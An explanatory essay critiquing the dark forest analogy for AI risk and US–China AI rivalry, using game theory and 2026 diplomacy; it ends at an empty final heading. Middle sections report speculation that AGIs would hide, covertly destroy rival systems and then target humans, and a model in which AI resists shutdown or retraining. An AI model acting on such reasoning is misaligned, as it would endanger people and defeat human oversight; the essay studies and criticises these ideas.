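# Critics of the dark forest analogy in arguments about AI risk and US–China rivalry

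## The dark forest argument and how it is applied to AI

The dark forest argument comes from *The Dark Forest*, a 2008 novel by the Chinese science fiction writer Liu Cixin and the sequel to *The Three-Body Problem*. A character in the novel concludes that any civilization does best to hide, and to destroy any other civilization it detects. Liu offers this as an answer to the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why astronomers have found no sign of alien life in a universe that seems able to support plenty of it. Some commentators have since applied the argument to the United States and China, which are competing to build the most capable artificial intelligence, and others to future AI systems that might come to treat one another as threats. Critics have attacked both uses, and some have attacked the argument itself.

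### The argument in the novel

In *The Dark Forest, Prologue* (Liu, 2015), the astrophysicist Ye Wenjie gives a younger scholar, Luo Ji, two axioms. The first is that "survival is the primary need of civilization." The second is that civilizations keep growing while the total matter in the universe stays the same. Ye compares reasoning from these axioms to Euclidean geometry. She thinks so few premises might be enough because every star looks like a point from far away, and distance hides the differences between societies. She also names two other concepts, chains of suspicion and the technological explosion, but leaves without explaining them, so Luo Ji has to work out the rest himself.

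The axioms alone give civilizations a motive for conflict, because growing civilizations will eventually want the same matter and each values its own survival above everything else. But two such civilizations could still trade, or divide the stars between them. *Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou's formal reconstruction, confirms that the conclusion does not follow from the axioms without further conditions. The argument relies mainly on the two extra concepts to reach that conclusion.

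A chain of suspicion starts when civilization A discovers civilization B. Zhang (2024) describes the chain in *The 'Three-Body Problem', the Imperative of Survival, and the Misogyny of Reactionary Rhetoric*: A cannot tell whether B is benevolent or malicious, whether B thinks A is benevolent, whether B thinks that A thinks B is benevolent, and so on without end. Peace is therefore not safe even if both sides are peaceful. A peaceful B that wrongly fears A may attack, and a peaceful A that realises this has a reason to attack first. Friendly messages don't help much, because a hostile civilization would send the same ones.

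The technological explosion is supposed to explain why a stronger civilization cannot safely leave a weak neighbour alone. A sudden leap in capability can make the weaker one dangerous before anyone can check its intentions. Whitman Cobb (2021), in *Sophons, Wallfacers, Swordholders, and the Cosmic Safety Notice*, describes the explosion as a civilization's ability to transform its technology when it faces an immediate threat. Distance makes the problem worse. In the novel, the alien fleet from the planet Trisolaris needs about four centuries to reach Earth, and the Trisolarans expect that humans could use the time to catch up. So they send proton-sized supercomputers ahead to sabotage physics experiments.

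In *The Dark Forest*, Luo Ji reasons that contacting another civilization gives away one's own existence, while ignoring it risks letting it catch up. The passage that gives the book its title describes every civilization as "an armed hunter" moving silently through the trees, and a hunter who finds any other life can only "open fire and eliminate them." Whitman Cobb gives a further reason to act quickly, since a civilization left alive might reveal the hunter's position to everyone else.

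The economics blogger Noah Smith argues in *The Dark Forest hypothesis is absurd* (2024) that hiding and striking are separate pieces of advice, and that striking needs much more support. Earlier science fiction writers, including David Brin, had imagined civilizations that keep quiet for fear of one or more exterminators somewhere in the galaxy, which Smith finds sensible enough. He rejects the further claim in Liu's version that extermination is the rational policy for everybody.

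Liu also limits the argument in a way that people who borrow it tend to leave out. Luo Ji calls the chain of suspicion "something that you don't see on Earth." In his account, humans belong to one species, have similar cultures, depend on the same ecosystem and live close together, so communication resolves suspicion after a level or two. Anyone who applies the argument to Washington and Beijing needs to explain why this no longer holds.

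An explanation is at least conceivable, because the story itself contains an exception to the exemption. On the eve of the decisive battle with the aliens, an officer hijacks a human warship and heads for deep space. Four more ships set out to capture it but join it after Earth's fleet loses. The commanders of the five ships, which carry about 2,000 people each, realise that attacking the others would improve their own chances of survival. None of them can be sure what the others are planning, and a battle follows. The crews share a species and a culture, but they no longer have a home to return to or enough supplies for everyone. Liu's dividing line therefore seems to depend on circumstances at least as much as on the difference between humans and aliens.

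The trilogy also includes restraint among aliens. Luo Ji stops the invasion by threatening to broadcast the location of Trisolaris, which would doom both worlds, and the resulting standoff lasts a long time. Whitman Cobb also discusses a "cosmic safety notice", a way for a civilization to announce that it is peaceful. If such a notice can work, the chain of suspicion can end.

### The security dilemma and neorealism

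Much of this argument resembles the security dilemma in international relations, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make others less safe. Two countries can enter an arms race this way even if neither wants a war. Suppose one builds missiles purely to deter an attack. Its neighbour can't be sure of the motive, so it builds its own missiles, which gives the first country a reason to build more.

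Neorealism is a theory about why states keep ending up in this position. No authority above them can enforce promises or protect the losers, and no state can be certain what the others intend. Political scientists call this lack of authority "anarchy". Kivilahti (2026) calls Kenneth Waltz's *Theory of International Politics* (1979) the most influential formulation of the idea.

The political scientist Stephen Dyson compared Waltz's theory with Liu's "cosmic sociology" in detail in 2019, and Zhang builds on that comparison. Both theories assume that survival is the highest need and that intentions are always uncertain. Both also disregard what happens inside each state or civilization. Neorealists treat all states as the same kind of unit, seeking survival whatever their form of government, and Luo Ji says of civilizations that "they're all identical." Ye makes the same simplification when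 she speaks of stars as points. Zhang describes the dark forest as a more extreme security dilemma, since the stakes of uncertainty are much higher.

Whitman Cobb calls dark forest theory "realism on a universal scale", and Luke Herrington, in *Why Western Strategists Should Continue Reading Liu Cixin's The Dark Forest* (2026), treats chains of suspicion as security dilemmas.

A chain of suspicion concerns what each side can know, while a security dilemma concerns what each side then does. States in a security dilemma have many options, such as building weapons more slowly or buying mainly defensive ones, and they can watch how the other side responds. Liu's civilizations have only one, a first strike to destroy the other side's ability to do harm before it attacks. And as Zhang notes, neorealists such as Waltz think that mutually assured destruction keeps the international system stable,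 so a theory with nearly the same premises as Liu's can lead to a long armed peace. The resemblance makes Liu's assumptions look more respectable but lends little support to his conclusion.

### Rivalry between states

A writer for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, applies the dark forest to distrust between China and the United States. The writer argues that this distrust comes from the two political systems and is unlikely to fade while they last. The writer also thinks the Chinese leadership fits Liu's assumptions especially well, because working out what it really believes is like trying to read the minds of the Trisolarans.

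In July 2026 an AI newsletter writer adapted the argument to explain why countries cooperate so little on AI, and called the result "dark model theory". Xi Jinping had just spoken at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, and 29 countries had joined a new Chinese-led organisation for AI cooperation. The Chinese company Moonshot had released Kimi K3, a model not far behind the best American ones, and had promised to publish its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and allow others to run it. One country's use of published weights takes nothing away from another's. Everyone would be better off if countries shared weights and safety tools and did not hoard scarce inputs such as chips. The writer explained why this is so hard to sustain by replacing Liu's premises one at a time.

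| Liu's argument | Dark model theory |
|---|---|
| Survival is the first need of a civilization. | Security is the first need of a state. |
| Civilizations grow, while total matter is constant. | Security depends, or seems to depend, on ever more capable AI, and the key inputs are scarce. |
| Chain of suspicion: neither side can know whether the other is peaceful. | A country willing to share struggles to do so with one that won't share back. |
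| Technological explosion: a weak rival can suddenly become dangerous. | Many people expect AI that improves itself, which could give one country an insurmountable lead. |
| Hide, and destroy any civilization you detect. | Don't cooperate, and undermine the other country's ability to advance. |

Nearly every replacement makes the argument milder. Unlike extinction, security comes in degrees, so a state that falls behind in AI may be in trouble but usually still exists and can respond. The third row changes the most. Fear that a partner will take and give nothing back differs from fear that the partner will destroy you, and it has an easier remedy, which is to stop sharing.

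The fourth premise is now about belief. The newsletter writer doubts that self-improving AI is coming, but argues that the theory works as long as enough people think it might be. This protects the theory from technical objections. It also means governments could weaken the theory by changing their minds, which Liu's civilizations could not do if technological explosions really happen.

As evidence that the incentives already operate, the writer cites American accusations that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's model Fable, a practice called "distillation". An accusation of copying is very different from a first strike. Dark model theory plausibly explains why rivals hold back their best technology, and perhaps why they obstruct each other, but it contains no argument that either country should attack.

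The newsletter writer makes one exception, for research on whether machines could be conscious. Dark forest thinking requires a prize, and no country would gain by answering this question first. A state that recognised a machine as a moral patient, a being whose interests count for their own sake, would take on responsibilities and lose some control over the machine. Countries might therefore study the question together, in a project similar to CERN, the European physics laboratory whose founding document excludes military work, or ITER, the fusion project in which China, Russia and the United States all take part.

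The writer concedes that some states would avoid a burdensome obligation, and replies that governments built human rights institutions even though some were bound to break the rules. That may be right, but the exception extends beyond consciousness. If the dark forest logic depends on a prize that only one side can win, it does not apply to any part of AI where both sides gain from the same result. Shared safety tools, which the writer also wants, look like such a case.

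### Rivalry between AI systems

People who apply the same reasoning to rival AIs have come to opposite expectations. Albert Wenger took the hopeful side in *A Dark Forest of ASIs*, a February 2025 post on the blog Continuations. He was replying to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had argued for a Manhattan Project to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks.

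Wenger answered that the nuclear analogy supports the opposite conclusion. He argued that mutually assured destruction prevented nuclear war, and that this was possible only because the bomb's secrets leaked early to the Soviet Union, which let a second power build it. By the same logic, the world would be safer with many superintelligences than with one. Each would know that a bid for domination might provoke the others to destroy it, so it might stay "dark", by which Wenger meant gathering enough resources to pursue its aims but too few to attract attention. This would not require the systems to share human values. Wenger granted that a group of them could still gang up on humanity, and he found it only "somewhat reassuring" that there may be stable equilibria, meaning sets of choices in which no side gains by changing its own choice alone.

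Mutually assured destruction is in tension with the dark forest, because it requires each side to show that it can hit back, while the dark forest depends on concealment. A superintelligence that stays small and unnoticed does not deter any particular rival, and an observer cannot tell whether it is content to remain small or is waiting until it is strong enough to act.

The second possibility worries A. Nobody, who wrote under that pseudonym on the Effective Altruism Forum about war between AGIs. An AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is an AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual tasks that people can. A. Nobody reaches nearly the same conclusion as Liu without mentioning him or using the term "security dilemma". The post argues that an AGI with almost any goal would see that rivals could get in its way, and that the surest protection is to remove them before they can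 act. It would hide, map the rival's hardware and backups, and strike once, within seconds. Humans would see an advanced system fail for no clear reason and would start rebuilding it.

In this account, even if 99% of AGIs prefer to cooperate, a single "hunter-killer" built to eliminate the others would force all of them to strike first. A. Nobody concludes that war among AGIs is close to certain, and that humans would be the next target because they could always build another rival.

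A. Nobody admits that this is speculation, and parts of the argument conflict. The attacker is supposed to wait until it can reach every backup, but A. Nobody also concedes that even a more advanced AGI probably could not wipe out another completely. An attacker that needs certainty but can't have it has a reason to hold off. A. Nobody's comparison of the hunter-killer to the first country with nuclear weapons, which pushed others into an arms race, is also weak. Those countries armed themselves and then mostly deterred each other, which is Wenger's point. The proposed evidence, a pattern of advanced AI projects collapsing without explanation, would be hard to use, because a competent attacker would make its work look like ordinary failure.

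The most important claim in the argument is that one hostile system makes attack the best policy for all the others, but A. Nobody gives less support for it than for the other claims. Whether the claim holds depends on how likely a strike is to succeed and how common hostile systems are.

### Two kinds of critic

Critics of these ideas address different arguments. Some dispute Liu's reasoning, as Smith does when he objects that civilizations with good telescopes could find each other even if none of them broadcast, and that universal extermination does not look like a robust equilibrium. Others, such as Heather Roff, make a case that does not depend on the novel. They criticise the arms race framing, which describes international competition in AI as a military race that one side must win.

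An objection to one of these arguments may not apply to the other. Even if Liu is wrong about aliens, the United States and China could still be in a dangerous race, because a race can be dangerous without anyone having a reason to strike first. And if claims of a race between states turned out to be exaggerated, A. Nobody's worry about machines would remain. Liu has denied that the trilogy is directly about relations between China and America, as Whitman Cobb notes, although many nationalist readers in China interpret it that way.

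## When striking first pays and when restraint is stable

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can help determine whether Liu's conclusion follows from his premises. Changkun Ou took this approach in *Dark Forest Theory* (April 2026) and checked the proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. Lean can confirm that the theorems follow from Ou's assumptions, but not that civilizations or states fit those assumptions.

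### Four routes to peace

Ou describes four situations in which both of Liu's axioms hold and peace is still possible. In the first, each side can verify that the other does not intend to attack, so striking gains nothing. In the second, an outside power enforces agreements, and it can deter attacks without catching every aggressor. If strikes succeed half the time, a one-in-four chance of destroying the attacker is enough to make waiting better. In the third, defences are so strong that a costly strike would always fail. In the fourth, the two sides interact often, so each can punish the other later. Ou's calculations don't use Liu's second axiom, about finite matter. Competition for resources may make hostility more common, but the case for striking has to rest on something else.

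Perfect verification is rare, so the stability of restraint depends largely on whether a peaceful side can show its intentions with more than words. A costly signal is an act that shows peaceful intent because a hostile actor would have too much to lose by imitating it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, found that such signals can work if trustworthy actors are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation.

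Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, describe Kydd's model as a game of two rounds in which each side cooperates or competes. A benign state gets 2 from mutual cooperation and 1 from exploiting a cooperative partner, while a hostile state's payoffs for these outcomes are reversed. Either kind gets 0 if both compete and −1 if the other side exploits it. With these payoffs, if each side sees a 20% chance that the other is benign, cooperating in the first round reliably signals that a state is benign when that round is worth between 40% and about 67% as much as the second. Below 40%, hostile states would cooperate too, to exploit their partner in the more valuable second round. Above 67%, benign states would find cooperating in the first round too risky. At 10% trust the range shrinks to between 20% and 25%, but it never disappears.

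When Yoder and Haynes had people play this game in a laboratory, signals did work best at intermediate stakes. But players cooperated much less often than the model predicts, and low initial trust held them back more than it predicts, so costly signals reduce mistrust but don't remove it. Liu's civilizations are also less able than states to use such signals. A state can start with a small one, such as cutting one weapons programme, while a civilization's first message reveals its location and so puts everything at stake.

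Repeated games offer another way to sustain restraint. Let w be what a side earns per round when both hold back, g what it earns by striking a side that holds back, and p what it earns when both strike, with p < w < g. Suppose each side holds back until the other strikes, and strikes in every round after that. The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff in the next round is worth compared with the same payoff now. An attacker gets g once and p from then on, while restraint brings w every time. Restraint is therefore the best reply when

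δ ≥ (g − w) / (g − p).

If w is 3, g is 5 and p is 1, the right-hand side is 2/4, so restraint holds as long as each side values the next round at least half as much as the present one. Longer gaps between rounds lower δ. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the gap can be almost 14 years, so civilizations four light-years apart, with a round trip of eight years, could meet the condition. Civilizations fifty light-years apart would need a much lower discount rate.

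Governments that are in contact every day would easily meet the condition of repeated interaction. But the victim can retaliate only if it survives. If one strike destroys the other side, the attacker has no retaliation to fear in later rounds.

### The threshold for striking

Ou's central calculation deals with that harder case, in which two civilizations have found each other and each must either strike or wait. The probability that a strike succeeds is q for both sides, and the probability that the other side strikes is r. The loss from extinction is M, and the loss from launching a strike is K.

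A civilization that waits dies if the other side strikes and succeeds, so its expected loss is rqM. One that strikes first is safe if it succeeds. If it fails, which has probability 1 − q, the target strikes back and succeeds with probability q. The expected loss from striking is therefore (1 − q)qM + K. Striking is better when rqM is larger than this, and dividing both sides by qM gives the threshold:

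r > r* = 1 − q + K/(qM).

Because survival comes before everything else, M is very large, so the last term is close to zero and the threshold is about 1 − q. Fearing extinction more cannot push the threshold below that, because a failed attack also risks extinction. This undercuts the idea that when survival is at stake, even the slightest fear justifies a strike.

Ou then supposes that a share π of civilizations attack no matter what. The rest face a stag hunt, a game in which mutual restraint and mutual attack are both equilibria, but restraint is better for both sides. Here, mutual restraint is an equilibrium as long as π is no higher than r*, and mutual attack is an equilibrium as long as r* is below 1.

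When a game has two equilibria, the risk-dominant one is safer for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Its action is the better reply when the other side is equally likely to choose either action. The table gives a civilization's chance of destruction when 5% of civilizations attack unconditionally and M is very large.

| What the other side does | q = 0.9, wait | q = 0.9, strike | q = 0.3, wait | q = 0.3, strike |
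|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strikes only if it is one of the 5% | 4.5% | 9% | 1.5% | 21% |
| Otherwise equally likely to strike or wait | 47% | 9% | 16% | 21% |
| Certainly strikes | 90% | 9% | 30% | 21% |

With q at 0.9, the threshold is 10%. Waiting is better if everyone outside the hostile 5% also waits, so peace is an equilibrium. But striking does much better in the middle row, so it is risk-dominant. With q at 0.3, the threshold rises to 70% and waiting does better in the middle row. Mutual attack is still an equilibrium, as the bottom row shows, but restraint is the safer choice. Striking stops being risk-dominant when q falls below (1 − π)/2, which is 0.475 in this example.

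Risk dominance matters when the two sides have slightly different information. Ou proves that if each sees only a noisy estimate of q, they end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium. Peace at q = 0.9 is therefore possible but fragile, and it would no longer be an equilibrium if the hostile share rose above 10%.

Two of Ou's assumptions favour the attacker. First, to account for the technological explosion, π also includes peaceful civilizations that might soon become able to destroy others. Ou acknowledges that this assumes a civilization able to attack would also be willing to. Second, the formula assumes that the attacker always fires first, even when both sides attack. If a coin toss decided who fired first, the threshold at q = 0.9 would rise from 10% to about 18%.

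### Why suspicion can stop growing

The chain of suspicion seems to make any such threshold irrelevant, because each level of fear adds to the one before. Under the usual formula, a threat estimated at 5% rises to 9.75% after one step, passes 50% after thirteen, and eventually reaches certainty.

That calculation wrongly assumes that a civilization which sees a 5% chance of attack will itself attack 5% of the time. If it strikes only when the chance of attack is above 10%, it has no reason to attack at all. Its rival can work this out, so further levels of reasoning leave the estimate at 5%. If the initial threat were 15%, everyone would strike at once. Suspicion can also climb gradually if some civilizations would strike at almost no provocation, but Liu's premises don't imply that such civilizations exist. Ou made the same mistake in an earlier version and corrected it in September 2026.

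In *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (2024), Kuusela and Roy appear to reach the opposite conclusion. In a Hobbesian trap, each side attacks because it fears that the other will. Karim Jebari and Niklas Olsson-Yaouzis argued in 2018 that first contact with aliens could create one, since neither side could communicate reliably and either might have devastating weapons. Kuusela and Roy tested the idea with simulated civilizations, including a strong one that expects a weaker one to overtake it.

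In the simulation, a civilization loses 1 point if it is destroyed. "Selfish" civilizations lose nothing by attacking, while "weakly universalist" ones, which would rather not destroy others, lose 0.1. At the first level of reasoning, a civilization assumes that its rival acts at random. At the second, it assumes that its rival is a first-level reasoner. The strong civilization always attacked if it was selfish. If it was universalist, it attacked at the first level when it was fairly sure that the other would overtake it, but never at the second, because it realised that a similar rival would gain nothing by attacking. Strikes reappeared only when each side thought there was a 50% chance that the other was selfish. The strong civilization then attacked in up to about 23% of cases, with a margin of error of nearly 25 percentage points.

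This result is weaker than the title suggests. Reasoning about how its rival thinks made the universalist civilization more peaceful when it knew the rival's values, but the danger returned when it was uncertain about them. The simulation also lets a stronger civilization destroy a weaker one within its range instantly and with certainty. In Ou's terms, q is then 1 for the stronger side and the threshold is close to zero, so some pre-emptive strikes are unsurprising.

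### Hiding, witnesses and unseen parties

A civilization can have good reason to hide even when it has no good reason to strike, because the case for hiding rests on much weaker assumptions. Hiding makes sense if some hostile civilizations exist, if broadcasting makes detection more likely, and if extinction is bad enough to outweigh the benefits of contact. It doesn't require strikes to succeed often or suspicion to escalate.

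Even hiding may fail if, as Smith argues, good telescopes can find civilizations that keep quiet. An advanced civilization could examine every star, or send probes, and destroy whatever it found. In the novel, Earth stays safe until someone sends a message, which suggests to Smith that Liu has assumed no one has powerful telescopes. Smith also asks who would do the exterminating if everyone avoided detection by building nothing visible. This second objection weakens the claim that everyone hunts more than it weakens the case for hiding, because a few hunters would be enough to keep the rest quiet, as in the older science fiction that Smith finds more sensible.

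Ou's simulations show that civilizations can hide without striking first. In one, ten of a hundred civilizations were hostile and 70% of strikes succeeded. The share of civilizations that broadcast fell from 70% to at most 5% in every run. Striking almost died out as well, although the formula made it risk-dominant. Most victims had not noticed their attacker, so striking them removed no immediate threat and could expose the attacker to others.

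In a second simulation, civilizations could grow and reason about their choices. Non-hostile civilizations struck 68% of the ones they found that were at least five times weaker, but only 1% of their equals. These strikes occurred even when there were no hostile civilizations, and nearly stopped when a strike took a hundred times more resources. The simulations are simplified, but they suggest that a large gap in capability is more dangerous than mistrust between equals.

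Witnesses add another cost to striking. Each third party that might see an attack lowers its expected payoff in Ou's model, and with enough allies behind the target, waiting is better whatever the target does. Philosophers have made a similar argument about Hobbes's state of nature, in which people live without a government. As *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* recounts, someone who always attacks first becomes the person everyone else wants to eliminate. (An assurance game is another name for a stag hunt.)

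*First Attack, Final Offensive* (2026), by the computer scientist Harvey Dam, considers witnesses that the attacker does not know about. Ten of the sixteen treatments of the decision to strike that Dam examined assume that all the players know about each other. One of the ten is a 2018 paper by Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis, which applies to first contact a Cold War game whose risk-dominant equilibrium is war. They warned, however, that concluding humans should strike first "might be premature". But in a 2024 paper, Jebari and Andrea Asker argued that finding one civilization nearby would suggest that many others exist unseen, and that something keeps them from attacking each other. If both sides drew that conclusion, they could avoid war.

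Dam asks how likely the involvement of unseen parties must be before it could overturn a decision, without guessing what those parties would do. In the main example, a civilization faces a known aggressor that will attack in every later step of the game. The civilization survives a step without an attack 90% of the time, an enemy attack kills it 99% of the time, and its own strike succeeds 90% of the time. Over three steps, it can expect to be present at the start of 2.63 if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing, so striking has an advantage of about 0.72 steps. An unseen party could cancel this advantage by helping the civilization if it holds back and attacking it if it strikes. That party could shift the comparison by up to 0.9 steps, so the critical probability of its involvement is 0.722/(0.722 + 0.9), or about 0.445.

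Up to that probability, striking is better whatever else the civilization believes about the unseen party, but above it, holding back is better under at least one possible belief. The threshold falls to 0.398 with six later steps and 0.039 with two hundred, because the party has more time to help or harm while the advantage of striking levels off.

The steep fall depends on unseen helpers who can make survival almost certain. Without any help from outsiders, the same three thresholds are 0.471, 0.473 and 0.474. Even then, the case for striking an aggressor that is certain to attack fails if there is an even chance that someone else will act. The case for doing nothing also fails at even odds, but the case for collaborating sometimes holds. With a known partner and sixty later steps, the threshold for collaborating is 0.459 if outsiders might help and 0.85 if they won't. Dam also constructs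 a case in which a strike protects whoever launches it, because it attracts a weak attacker whose presence diverts a stronger one. Dam recommends neither striking nor holding back, and the result is a warning against basing either policy on the known rival alone.

### Trade between humans and AI

*AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein 2026) applies similar reasoning to conflict between humans and AI. It considers AI systems with roughly human-level abilities, or somewhat above, whose goals differ from their owners'. Current law treats such a system as property. Its owner would want to shut it down or retrain it, and the system would have a reason to resist. In the paper's model, each side can attack by trying to disempower the other permanently, or ignore the other and pursue its own goals. The payoffs below list the AI first.

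| | Humans attack | Humans ignore |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| AI ignores | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is worse than a stag hunt. Attacking has the higher payoff whatever the other side does, so mutual attack is the only equilibrium, even though both sides would do better in peace. The payoffs are those of the repeated game described earlier, multiplied by a thousand, but repetition can't make peace stable here if an attack removes the other side for good.

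Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be a fragile solution. Humans would have to give up enough to make obedience worthwhile for the AI, and still prefer the arrangement to leaving the AI alone. Salib and Goldstein show that lowering the 5,000 payoff to 3,999 makes this impossible. They instead propose rights to hold property, make contracts and sue for harm. Nobody could enforce a contract in which each side promised not to destroy the other, because a breach would leave no one to sue. But courts could enforce small exchanges, such as computing power for a cancer treatment, and a side that attacked would lose all future exchanges.

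Peace becomes an equilibrium in this game only if trade makes it worth at least 5,000 to each side. Mutual attack would remain an equilibrium, so trade would turn the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If the other payoffs stayed the same, peace would be risk-dominant only if it were worth more than 6,000 to each side.

The argument could fail as AI becomes more capable. Salib and Goldstein exclude systems strong enough to overpower humanity reliably, and argue that humans could remain useful trading partners even to AI that was better at every task. This is the principle of comparative advantage, by which each side can gain by specialising in what it does relatively well. But the principle shows only that trading is better than not trading. An AI that could seize human land, energy and computers at little risk would compare trade with taking everything, and humans who expected AI to become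 that powerful would have a reason to attack first.

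## Whether US–China competition in AI fits the analogy

In April 2019 Heather Roff, then a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published *The Frame Problem* in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Roff criticized the arms race framing, not Liu's reasoning. In *Dealing realistically with the artificial intelligence revolution*, the magazine's editor, John Mecklin, quotes Roff's central claim that a contest over technology spanning whole economies as well as warfare is not an arms race. Roff warned that describing the contest in military terms could lead governments to adopt policies that escalate the rivalry and make a real conflict more likely. Mecklin adds that AI is many technologies, and that most of their uses are probably not military.

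Roff's argument also counts against the dark forest analogy, although Roff was not writing about it. Liu's civilizations compete only for matter, and the loser dies. If AI is a collection of technologies spread across hospitals, banks, factories and armies, a country can lead in some and trail in others, and no single defeat ends the competition. People who expect superintelligence reject this picture because they think one system could soon outdo all the others in every field.

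### Whether there is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, cites Roff and adds a test based on Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under this definition, two or more countries increase their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, and they do so because of each other and not for domestic reasons. They must also have roughly comparable capabilities and closely connected foreign and defence policies. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5% a year after inflation. In an arms race it exceeds 10% and can reach 20 or 25%.

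Scharre thought that the United States and China arguably met the conditions on capabilities and policies, but that AI did not meet the one on spending. Bloomberg Government estimated that the US military spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7% of its budget of more than $700 billion. Private companies spent far more, but mostly not on weapons.

These numbers don't quite match the definition, because Wallace's threshold concerns growth and 0.7% is a share of one year's budget. A small share can grow very fast. In *超越“修昔底德陷阱”?* ("Beyond the Thucydides Trap?", 2025), Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, cites a report that US government contracts for AI rose from about $355 million in 2022 to $4.6 billion by August 2023. That increase of nearly 1,200% would add only about 0.6% to a $700 billion budget. If AI makes up 1% of military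 spending and other spending stays the same, AI spending has to grow elevenfold in a year to push total growth to 10%.

More recent figures do not clearly overturn Scharre's conclusion. In an October 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Scharre put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget and called the rivalry an "adoption competition". Cai's figure is much larger, about $25.2 billion in the 2025 budget, but it covers whole programmes that include AI and autonomous systems, and it is still less than 4% of the 2020 budget. Cai also notes that world military spending grew by 9.4% in 2024, which is close to Wallace's threshold, but a world total can't show that Washington and Beijing are driving each other's spending.

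Military use of AI has grown. Cai writes that the Pentagon's Project Maven, which uses machine learning to analyse satellite images, raised the number of targets identified from about 30 an hour to 80. Scharre prefers to call military AI competition between the US and China a security dilemma, and identifies two ways it could leave both countries worse off.

One danger is that if a military lets machines make decisions faster than people can, its rivals may feel they have to do the same, until nobody can control how a war escalates or ends. Automated trading creates a similar problem for stock exchanges, but they can halt trading when prices move too fast, whereas no authority can halt a war. The other danger is that militaries will skip tests to field a system first. Scharre's example is the V-22 Osprey aircraft, whose developers were under pressure to meet deadlines and carried out only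 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect. That effect later caused a crash that killed 19 people.

Scharre's argument therefore undermines the "dark forest" label more than the worry behind it. It does weaken the case for a first strike, since both dangers come from haste and can arise even if a country doesn't believe its rival wants to destroy it.

### How the two countries differ from Liu's civilizations

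Liu's civilizations cannot see each other until it is too late, do not trade, rarely talk, and can destroy each other with a single strike. The United States and China differ from them on all four points, although some of these differences are less secure than others.

The United States and China can see much of each other's AI development. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that a project to build superintelligence would need enormous data centres, which a rival could observe by satellite, and that energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would also reveal it. A rival can't easily observe how capable the resulting system is. Cai points out that during the Cold War each side could count warheads and missiles, while nobody can tell a model's abilities or military uses from its hardware. In the interview Scharre made the same point about drone swarms,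 saying that a country can count its enemy's tanks but may have to fight to learn whose algorithm is better. This uncertainty can still cause suspicion, but it is about how strong a known rival is rather than whether a rival exists.

Cai's argument centres on trade and concerns the "Thucydides trap", not Liu's novel. Graham Allison popularised the term for the idea that a rising power and the established power it threatens tend to go to war. Cai thinks AI strengthens this tendency in some ways, because power can shift in years rather than decades, each side fears it will soon lose its chance to act, and almost any civilian advance might have a military use. Cai also cites RAND's warning of "first-move instability", in which AI makes waiting riskier because an opponent could disable communications before a war begins.

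But Cai argues that other forces hold the rivals together, and calls the result 共生性竞争, "symbiotic rivalry". American companies design the leading chips, Taiwanese and South Korean companies manufacture them, and China refines rare earths, packages and tests chips, and buys more chips than any other country. Neither the United States nor China could cut the other off without seriously damaging itself. They also share risks, such as loss of control over AI, and their researchers use the same open-source code and benchmarks. Some safety work reverses the security dilemma, because a country that makes its models more transparent and controllable gives its rival less to fear.

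The economic part of this argument is the most vulnerable, because the rivalry can reduce the interdependence that is supposed to restrain it. Both governments are trying to depend less on each other. By Cai's figures, the United States has about 74% of the world's advanced AI computing power and China about 14%, and Washington restricts chip exports partly to preserve that gap. The two presidents did not discuss chip controls when they met in May 2026. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) attributes this partly to China's progress towards self-sufficiency, which had made relief from the controls less urgent.

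The biggest difference for now is that the victim could retaliate. In the novel, a successful strike leaves nobody to hit back. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and an attack on data centres would leave those weapons intact, so an American or Chinese leader who ordered such an attack would have to expect retaliation.

### The talks of 2026

Washington and Beijing also talk to each other, and in 2026 they began regular talks about AI. Before the May summit in Beijing, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) acknowledged that earlier official talks justified some scepticism but argued for trying again, because people anywhere could misuse a powerful model, whichever country built it. After the summit, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed to reporters, including The Standard, that the two presidents had agreed to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

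They met again in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' announcements, which describe a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The American text uses "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI in general, where the Chinese text uses "AI". According to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026), the governments also agreed to speed up work on communications for military crises. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026) reports better tariff terms for $30 billion of "non-sensitive goods" in each direction, and plans for the presidents to meet twice more that year.

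Two civilizations in a dark forest could not set up an incident channel or a dialogue. If an AI system causes damage across a border, the government responsible can use the channel to explain at once that it was an accident, which can ease suspicion that the damage was deliberate. But a hostile government could use the channel to lie. Neither a channel nor a dialogue limits what either country builds or lets either inspect the other's projects.

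Many other issues remained unresolved. Shortly before the September summit, Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, noted that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May and that chips with export licences were still not shipping. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, point out that the September summit also ended without a formal AI agreement. Xi called for human control of AI while Trump resisted curbs, and The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) lists trade and Taiwan among the disputes that persisted.

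### The case that the analogy fits

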